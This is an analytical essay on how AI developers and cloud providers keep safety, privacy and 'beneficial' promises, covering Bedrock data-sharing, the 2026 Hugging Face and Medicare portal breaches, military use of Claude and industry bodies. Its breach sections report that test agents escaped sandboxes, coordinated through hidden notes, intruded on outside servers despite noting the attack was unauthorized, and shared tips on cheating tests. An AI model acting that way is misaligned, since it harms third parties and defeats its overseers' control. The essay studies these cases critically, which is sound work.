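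This arrangement gives a developer some influence over customers it doesn't deal with directly. But Anthropic depends on Amazon to enforce its rules, using evidence from traffic that Anthropic can't read. Amazon also loses revenue whenever it suspends a customer. Its terms say that it "may" suspend access, so it could let an offender continue without breaking them. An outsider can check that the rules exist, but would need records of Amazon's investigations to know how often Amazon enforces them.

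### Privacy and the detection of misuse

Cloud providers promise customers such as banks that the developer can't see their prompts, and they promise the public that somebody is watching for misuse. They have to reconcile these promises, and Amazon changed how it did so twice in 2026.

In April, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* still promised "no human review of, or access to, user inputs or model outputs". AWS used only software to classify prompts and answers by type of harm and to detect recurring behaviour. It could share anonymised totals with developers, but did not store the prompts or answers or pass them on.

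In June, Anthropic's stronger models came with different data-sharing terms. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to let Amazon send their prompts and the answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. Customers could not choose another setting, and with earlier models the data had stayed inside AWS. Amazon said in its announcement, quoted in *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, that keeping the data for a time lets Anthropic find patterns of misuse "not visible from a single exchange".

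A good reason to keep records of customers' exchanges is that misuse can be spread across many requests. An attacker planning to break into a bank's network could split the job into fifty questions, each of which a student might ask. Software that keeps no record of earlier exchanges is unlikely to detect this, while a reviewer with a month of traffic might. But a bank that uses Bedrock may have chosen it because its data would stay there.

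AWS has since taken over the human review that Anthropic requires, and states that it "does not share your content with model providers today". The word "today" leaves AWS free to start sharing later. Customers who accepted the June setting can keep it, but AWS recommends that they switch to the new one, since the old setting still permits sharing that AWS no longer does.

Customers eligible for a scheme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can use Fable without having their traffic retained until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS plans to retain their traffic too, for automated checks, but to let them supply the storage and hold the encryption keys, which would give them more control over who opens their records. Until then, anyone who steals an exempt customer's login could be harder to catch, because AWS would have no stored history to search.

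The present arrangement keeps the promise about developers but drops April's promise that no person would read the prompts. It also splits the evidence of abuse between companies. Anthropic knows most about how people abuse Claude but can't examine what they do on Bedrock, while Amazon can't see what the same people do with Claude on Google's cloud. An attacker could divide the work between the two clouds. Industry groups such as the Coalition for Secure AI already work on common security practices, and the companies could exchange warning signs without exchanging prompts. But Anthropic couldn't tell from an anonymised total that one person is behind two accounts.

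### What service cards, transparency notes and certificates show

Customers who can't inspect a model have to rely on documents about it. Amazon publishes AI Service Cards for its own AI services and models. A card typically describes the intended uses, the known limits, some of Amazon's design choices and how to get good results. Microsoft's Transparency Notes are similar but focus more on the choices customers make when building a system around the model. If Amazon warns in a card that a speech service performs worse in noisy rooms, a hospital can decide not to use it in an emergency ward.

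These documents are written by the companies and describe a product in general rather than a particular customer's use of it. A customer can test some of the statements on its own data but generally can't repeat the company's tests on the company's data. The documents help careful buyers most, and they give customers specific statements to cite in a complaint if the product doesn't behave as described.

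In December 2023, two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must assess the risks and effects of its AI, decide how to treat them, assign responsibility for the work, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside certification body then examines the records, interviews staff and returns for periodic checks. AWS announced a certificate covering Bedrock and three other services in November 2024, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025.

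The certificate is evidence that a company has these routines and that an auditor found them in use. It does not certify that a model is safe, and the standard sets no minimum score on tests of, for example, cyberattack skill. Two certified companies could assess the same risk and make opposite decisions about releasing a model. A buyer should also check the certificate's scope, because one for a hosting service may not cover the laboratory where a developer trains its next model. In 2026 OpenAI's most serious known security failures began in such a setting.

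### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that protect its public products. It ran the models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the open internet. But the models could install software through an internal service called Artifactory, and they used that service to get out of the sandboxes.

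OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents stuck on very hard problems began looking for the answers elsewhere. They left notes for one another in Artifactory, used flaws in it to reach the internet, and worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers. They found users' login credentials already exposed online and combined them with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. No human had told them to attack the company. The intrusion continued after one agent noted in its written reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized".

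OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signals that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an evaluation that was using Artifactory in this way, but the on-call team advised that it didn't need to stop. After the agents' activity brought Artifactory down on 4 July, responders found that an intruder had gained full control of it. They repaired it and told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw. OpenAI restarted its cyberattack tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

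Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and announced it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and on 20 July the two companies compared credentials and found they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI informed Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had detected the intrusion first. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed only after the threat was over and the FBI had been alerted.

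By 28 July OpenAI had also found that its models had entered four accounts on four other services during the incident, and said it was notifying the services' owners. It published its full technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour the same day.

The usual division of cloud duties accounts for parts of this. Users had left credentials in public, and Hugging Face's own software had flaws. On Modal, a cloud platform, an agent took over a customer's application that required no login, but Modal's platform was not breached. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's scheme, the customer would lead the response in that case. But none of these parties had let the agents escape. The scheme assigns responsibility for repairing a system after an attack, but it does not cover a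 developer whose agents attack other systems during a test.

### The Medicare portal breach

OpenAI discovered an earlier intrusion only because the Hugging Face case prompted it to start reviewing past training and testing for other victims. It found that its models had accessed the websites of several Australian public bodies in June.

The most serious case concerned a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had asked an experimental model to work out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in different parts of the state of Victoria. The model struggled to find the figure. It found a way into the non-public part of the portal, ran commands there, and read internal files and source code. OpenAI found no evidence that it had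 reached anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
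| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the incident |

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. It also set up an inquiry to consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had missed the intrusion.

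The government lost some time after the email arrived, but OpenAI had known for at least four weeks before sending it. OpenAI's email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement of 28 September, which Gibson quotes, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Further investigation may explain the change, but for those 18 days the agency had a more reassuring account than the facts supported.

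In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and the response. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee in October.

### Which promises applied

Much of what OpenAI had promised about security did not apply to these events. Its usage policies bind customers, but here OpenAI was running its own models. The safeguards on its public products were off in the Hugging Face tests and incomplete in the Medicare case. OpenAI argues in its technical report that its production guardrails would have recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unsafe. That offers its customers some reassurance, but it did not help Hugging Face. The *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development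 only for models at the Critical threshold, and OpenAI did not classify any model as Critical until September.

OpenAI did have a published promise about telling other organisations of flaws in their systems, its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*. Under the policy, OpenAI prefers to report flaws through a security email address, and its message to Services Australia took roughly that form. As a researcher's report of a vulnerability, the message was courteous and included an offer of help. But OpenAI's model had already entered the system through the flaw. A government that has suffered a break-in needs to be told at once, through someone with the authority to act, and the policy was poorly suited to that.

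The choice of category also affected how fast OpenAI told the public. It handled the Hugging Face case as a conventional security incident and disclosed its role the day after identifying it. In another case, its agents used a German wiki as a message board where, Fortune (2026) reports, they shared tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI classed this as misalignment and, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, handled disclosure differently. Reuters found that the company's leaders had known for weeks without disclosing it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The same article says that an EU code of practice OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that the wiki case does not clearly fit either category.

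OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, already covered loss of control and had a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders. What a company must report under such a promise depends on which incidents count as critical. Australia's deputy prime minister called the figures in the Medicare portal "not particularly sensitive", so a company that judged incidents by the harm done could rank the breach low, even though an agent had broken into a government server unasked. In September OpenAI announced a new framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, including cases where models act without authorisation. Outsiders could hold the company to this framework most easily if it set a disclosure deadline that started when staff first found an intrusion, however they later classified it.

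## What "beneficial to society" commits a company to

Across their documents, companies mean at least four different things by a promise to benefit society. The promise also has no deadline to check, whereas anyone with the dates can see whether a company kept a promise to report a break-in within 72 hours.

OpenAI and Anthropic treat making AI turn out well for humanity as their mission. Amazon tends to use "beneficial" to mean particular projects. In a statement a year after the 2023 White House commitments, which included a promise to help with society's greatest challenges, Amazon gave drug discovery, curing diseases and better crop yields as examples. In its 2018 principles, Google said it would go ahead where it believed the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks. In its charter of the same year, OpenAI promised "broadly distributed benefits" from artificial general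 intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

As with "safe", a company can keep the promise in one sense and break it in another. It might use a model to discover an antibiotic while criminals use the same model to steal more than the antibiotic is worth. Or it might do far more good than harm but leave nearly all the gains with its shareholders. A mission to benefit society is compatible with almost any short-term result, because the company can treat present harm as necessary for a good outcome later.

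### How the wording changed

| Document | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tax filings | For 2022: AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Filed in late 2025: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |
| Google's AI principles | 2018: a list of "AI applications we will not pursue", including weapons | February 2025: "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" |
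| Anthropic's certificate of incorporation | 2021: "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" | Later versions, up to 2024: "the long term benefit of humanity" |

*Does AI serve society or shareholders*, from The Fletcher School, compares the filings and shows that OpenAI removed the words about financial return and the word "safely" from its mission statement. The words about financial return no longer fitted a company with investors. The removal of "safely" worried people more, and Fortune (2026) linked it to the restructuring that gave those investors a share of the profits. But the new statement closely follows a sentence in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which went on to say that OpenAI would try to build "safe and beneficial" AGI. In 2025, OpenAI therefore chose the shorter of two statements it already had, and its tax filing now gives the goal without the condition that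 AI be safe.

The charter also promised that if a careful project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This promise is unusually specific, and outsiders could look for the act it describes, but OpenAI would decide which projects were careful enough to qualify.

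Google's change was larger. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) uses screenshots of the old page to show that Google removed the whole passage on applications it would not pursue. Besides weapons, that passage had ruled out surveillance that violates international norms. In the replacement, quoted in *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (Jersey Evening Post, 2025), Google promises oversight in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

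Google gave two reasons for dropping its pledge not to use AI for weapons. One was that the technology had evolved since 2018, according to TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025). That explains why the list might need updating, but not why weapons should come off it. The other, quoted from the company's blog in The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025), was that "democracies should lead in AI development". This is a reasonable argument, because a democracy's armed forces may need good AI to defend it, but it also narrows the "society" that benefits to a group of allied countries. Senator Markey's office's *Letter to Google on AI Principles revisions* objected that the company's new language was vague. A single weapons contract would have shown that Google had broken its old pledge, whereas Google can now sign one and argue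 that its oversight was appropriate.

Anthropic's edit was minor, and Willison (2026) compared the filings and found Anthropic's much less interesting than OpenAI's. But the phrase "long term" makes the purpose harder to test, because no result in the next few years could count against it. Elsewhere Anthropic describes its mission as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI", which nearly defines benefit as avoiding disaster.

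Anthropic's purpose has some legal force because the company is a public benefit corporation, a business that pursues a stated public good alongside profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that Delaware law lets the directors of such a company balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This protects directors who give up profit for the public's sake, but the public can't force them to do so, because only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balance. The company need only report to shareholders every two years on how it has promoted the benefit. OpenAI's business has had the same legal form since the 2025 restructuring.

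### Why it is the hardest promise to check

Amazon gives the example of crop yields. If harvests improve in 2027, some of the improvement will come from the weather, new seeds and cheaper fertiliser. To find AI's share, a researcher would need a baseline, an estimate of the harvest without AI. For a company whose mission is to benefit humanity, the baseline is the whole world without that company, which nobody can observe.

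People would also have to agree on how to measure benefit, and there is no accepted way to weigh a new drug against a lost job, or cheaper software against a rise in fraud. "Humanity" includes both the bank that saves money with a chatbot and the clerk it no longer employs, so a company can nearly always point to somebody who gained. Without a deadline, a company can also say that a benefit it has not yet delivered is still coming.

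Companies often count their own efforts instead of the benefits to society. Amazon's statement lists more than 70 responsible AI features, more than 500 papers and other publications, and tens of thousands of hours of staff training. These may all be worthwhile, but the statement gives no figure for what anyone gained from them.

A promise that outsiders could check might read as follows (the details are invented):

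> In January 2027 we will give 100 public clinics in Kenya free use of our model for reading chest X-rays. Another 100 clinics will get it in January 2028, and a lottery will decide which clinics go first. A university that we do not fund will compare how many tuberculosis cases the two groups find during 2027, and will publish the result by June 2028, whatever it is. If the first group has not found at least 10% more cases than the second, we will pay for a year of conventional screening at all 200 clinics.

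Here the clinics that wait provide the baseline, the patients are the beneficiaries, and the company has agreed in advance to a result that could embarrass it. The promise is less ambitious, since it covers 200 clinics rather than all of humanity. The company could also keep it while its other products did great harm. A test like this works for a project, but nobody has a comparable one for a company's overall effect on the world.

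### Claude, Maven and the strike on Minab

"Beneficial" is harder to apply to military use, because an army may see a benefit in what the people it attacks see as a harm.

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program for planning strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, the contract that Google's employees protested against in 2018. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the system to identify priority targets and help choose weapons in the American air campaign against Iran. Claude was one of the AI models in the system.

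On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported that the strike killed 157 people, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian officials put the toll at 168, NDTV reports. By late October, the Pentagon had not published the findings of its own investigation.

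Reports largely agree that the underlying mistake was relying on outdated intelligence. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that the building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door, and that officers at US Central Command set the coordinates from old data. An analyst had flagged the changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

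The dispute is over how much AI contributed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. The compound had probably been on a target list the military had built up over decades, and Maven used Claude to scan and summarise documents. On this account, more AI might have prevented the strike, since a simple internet search turned up the school.

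Bloomberg's later investigation, which EconoTimes summarises, attributed a larger role to Maven. Military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much, and specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. The two accounts are compatible. People left the wrong label in the records, Maven's recommendations reproduced the error, and staff had less time to notice it because the process had shrunk from hours to minutes. Neither account establishes what Claude did. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which is a much bigger role than summarising documents.

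Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, denies that AI picks the targets. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports his claim that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. That comes to about 14 seconds per strike. Other people also review the targets, but the figure suggests how brief a human decision can be.

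Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said the use had not violated the company's policies. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026), he said Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models, but thought it had followed the principle that "a human makes the final decision". As the article points out, he could not know this without knowing how the military used Claude. He may have been relying on the Pentagon's general procedures, which do put a person in charge, but a person who approves a target every 14 seconds would still satisfy the principle as he stated it.

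There is little evidence on whether military AI reduces civilian deaths overall. Albergotti compares it to self-driving cars, which have fewer accidents than human drivers, but adds that automation also allows many more strikes, so the total number of errors could rise. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) analysed early American use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. Even if military AI did reduce deaths overall, that would not show that its harms and benefits were fairly distributed, since the families in Minab were harmed by a campaign meant to benefit others.

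Anthropic's two limits on military use are much easier to apply than the word "beneficial". It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and President Trump accused it of endangering troops, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’*. The Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California called this retaliation and blocked the attempt to cut ties with Anthropic, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026). An appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. Sankar said the Pentagon had by then replaced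 Claude with models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and others, with no operational impact.

### The argument for building frontier models

Anthropic's founders believed that the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technical development and sales, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The fuller argument is that powerful AI will come anyway, that careful builders make it safer, and that influence requires being at the frontier. A careful company would then benefit society by building frontier models itself, compared with a world in which less careful companies lead. Nobody can observe that world, so the argument depends on whether its premises are true.

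It is plausible that powerful AI will come anyway, but that doesn't settle when it will come, and Mowshowitz's objection that Anthropic spurs its rivals on applies here too. Amodei once acted on a similar worry. He said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, partly because it did not want to start a race. The reply is that OpenAI released ChatGPT and the race began regardless. This is good evidence that one company's restraint cannot stop AI, but weaker evidence about how much one company affects the speed of its development, because Anthropic then joined the race.

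One objection to the claim that careful developers make AI safer is that competition makes them less careful, as Anthropic's abandoned stopping rule and OpenAI's provision about rivals suggest. Society could end up with another powerful developer and little extra care. Defenders can reply that good practices spread, as safety frameworks did, and that some dangers appear only in the strongest models, so someone careful needs to have those models. The second reply is stronger, but it justifies building such models for study more easily than selling them to more than 100,000 customers, unless sales are the only way to pay for the research.

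OpenAI's 2018 charter argued that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence and that it also had to be at the cutting edge. Yet the 2015 open letter helped give the industry the word "beneficial", and it came from researchers with no product to sell. Anthropic was at the frontier and still could not make the Pentagon accept two limits. But a company with a weak model would have had nothing worth withholding, and Anthropic's refusal brought the question of military limits before federal judges, one of whom sided with it. How much influence Anthropic had depends on the terms its replacements accepted. If those terms allow the uses Anthropic refused, its place at the frontier got it a hearing but did not change what the military can do with AI.

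## Industry bodies through which companies coordinate

When Anthropic refused two military uses of Claude, the Pentagon replaced the company with its competitors. A developer that delays a release for more testing can also lose customers to competitors. This risk is smaller if companies agree on common practices, and since 2016 they have set up several bodies that could help them agree. The three main ones exchange information and publish advice, but none can fine a member for ignoring the advice. Three developers are now planning a body that might do more.

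| | Partnership on AI (2016) | Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Coalition for Secure AI (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 100 companies, universities, media organisations and campaign groups | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Founders included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI; others joined later |
| Funding | Companies and charitable foundations | Members' fees | Sponsoring companies' fees |
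| Who decides | A board from companies and non-profits | A board of members' representatives | A board of leading sponsors, with a technical committee |
| Main output | Guidance on AI-made media and on releasing models | Information-sharing, research grants, technical guidance | Free guides and tools for securing AI systems |
| Power over members | Cannot inspect or fine them | Has announced no power to inspect or fine them | Cannot inspect or fine them |

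The Partnership on AI began with five large companies and is now a broad forum. In 2023 it published guidance on synthetic media (images, audio and video made with AI). OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC were among the first to endorse the guidance, and endorsers agreed to write up cases in which they had applied it. These accounts give outsiders some evidence, although each company chooses and describes its own cases. Partners can also leave at any time, as the Chinese search company Baidu did in 2020.

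The Frontier Model Forum is much narrower. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, it does not lobby, and it focuses on serious risks to public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least a year. Under the Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must be able to develop such models or deploy them at scale, so a cloud provider could qualify by hosting other companies' models.

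The Forum's executive director described its work to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) reports more than $10 million in funding for AI security research and evaluations over nearly three years. The money is useful to academics, but Microsoft received about a thousand times as much from OpenAI in a single quarter of 2026.

The Coalition for Secure AI works on the routine protection of AI systems, such as checking that nobody has tampered with a model before a company installs it. It operates under OASIS Open, an established standards organisation, and anyone can use the coalition's guides. In July 2026, technology companies formed another group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026).

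Amazon, Google and Microsoft have joined all three of the main bodies, so cloud providers belong to the same groups as the developers whose models they sell. These three companies make up half of the Forum's members. Every member except Meta owns part of another member or is partly owned by one. These ties may make it easier for members to tell each other about security flaws, but they also make it harder to imagine Amazon voting to discipline Anthropic, even if the Forum's rules allowed it.

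A jailbreak is a repeatable technique for getting round a model's safeguards, and two companies may disagree about how serious one is. The Frontier Model Forum's latest project is a common scale for rating them, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Assessors score how much ability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that gets a model to recite a textbook attack should therefore rank below one that gets it to break into many kinds of system. Cloud providers and developers need to work together on such problems, and a shared rating could help. Amazon, for example, could use one to tell Anthropic how urgent a problem on Bedrock is without handing over a customer's prompts. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings,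 and has asked for public comments by 21 December 2026.

### What the Forum's members tell one another

In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The agreement, described in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, limits sharing to member firms and to three subjects. Members can report flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data. They can share signs of attempts to steal or manipulate a model, including who might be behind them. They can also report dangerous abilities, such as skill at designing weapons, attacking computers or acting without human direction.

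The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security. Suppose Anthropic finds a prompt that makes Claude write malicious software and warns the other companies. Google may try the prompt on Gemini, train Gemini to refuse it and add it to future tests, but may not use what it learns to make Gemini better at programming.

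Competition law and trade secrets further limit what members share. American antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to discuss prices or agree on when to release products, and no developer wants to reveal how it trains its models. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but its public accounts don't list what members must leave out. Warning other members about a jailbreak carries fairly low legal risk, but agreeing to delay their next models until they had all fixed it would be much riskier, even though it might do more for safety.

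Meserole told the subcommittee that companies needed clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law lets them share, and on whether information they voluntarily give a government agency could become public. Until companies get that guidance, those with cautious lawyers will probably withhold some information they could legally share.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much good the exchange has done. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum has also used the exchange to write guidance and build test data on requests that could serve either a researcher or an attacker. In May it reported "concrete safety and security improvements" but gave no count of warnings and no example of a flaw that one member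 fixed because another had found it. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. Publishing the number of warnings, or the typical time from a warning to a fix, would reveal much less.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Services Australia in 2026. Neither organization could have received warnings under this agreement because neither belongs to the Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and says it will explore sharing with governments. These plans would not necessarily reach a company or agency that happens to have what an agent is looking for.

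The Forum separates voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority, usually because a law requires it. It wants reporting duties to cover only incidents above a clear threshold, and thinks voluntary channels suit near misses better. This makes sense because engineers will be less candid with other companies if each conversation might trigger a legal duty, and a regulator that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook a serious one. The Forum also wants deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis.

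But OpenAI's experience shows the weakness of letting companies handle near misses themselves. In late May 2026, about six weeks before the Hugging Face breach, its staff noticed unauthorised internet access that could have counted as a near miss. OpenAI's delay of at least four weeks in reporting the Medicare breach also weakens the case for waiting for a thorough analysis. A law could require a short notice at once and a full analysis later, which would address most of the Forum's concern about hasty reports.

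### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Companies can coordinate without going through any of these bodies. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always been there. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US government's standards institute chose to withstand quantum computers.

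Security researchers call this approach coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can repair it before telling the public. Those people usually work for the product's maker, as when OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in Artifactory. But nobody owns the mathematics behind encryption, and repairing a flaw there requires banks, governments and everyone else to switch to different encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore reported to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are keeping their methods secret, have restricted access to the findings, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks.

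In the days before the statement, a run of announcements left even security experts unsure how worried to be, and cryptocurrencies fell sharply, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). On Monday 30 November, Anthropic said that its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster switch to newer encryption because of what AI companies had told it in private, and eight technology companies backed the call. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

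Saturday's statement cleared up some of this by distinguishing the new weaknesses from Anthropic's earlier work on post-quantum methods. The government issued a matching statement, in which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, reminded the companies that they had promised in the 2026 White House accord to act responsibly.

One promise in the joint statement is easy to check. Both companies said they would finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and would move critical systems sooner. Nobody outside the companies can check their claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", because they are also withholding the exact dates of discovery. They may have good security reasons for that, but after the Medicare case outsiders have some reason to want the dates eventually.

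The companies also used the statement to defend their research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This may well be right, and the fact that two laboratories found weaknesses separately makes it more plausible that a third could. The argument also suits companies that want to keep building such models, though a joint warning can serve both their interests and the public's.

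### From a supervised regulator to a private one

Neither the Forum nor a joint statement can force a company to act. Several proposals in 2026 aimed to fill this gap with a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning the industry runs and pays for it, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

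In April, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposed that Congress turn the Frontier Model Forum into a body of this kind. Google adopted the structure in a June policy paper, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Meanwhile, the government had been improvising. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable the model, and lifted them only after informal negotiations.

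Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own proposal for a new standards body on 14 July. Kahn (2026) summarises the proposal in *A FINRA for AI?*. Leading developers would fund the body, and its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. The body would decide which models counted as frontier and test them for dangerous abilities. At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, the government could require them for any model sold in the United States. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful.

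According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported three days after the essay that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the new body would have reported to the SEC. But a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, and the plan for federal oversight stalled.

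Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing an AI safety standards body before Dario Amodei publicly called for joint testing and auditing on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body would have no government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

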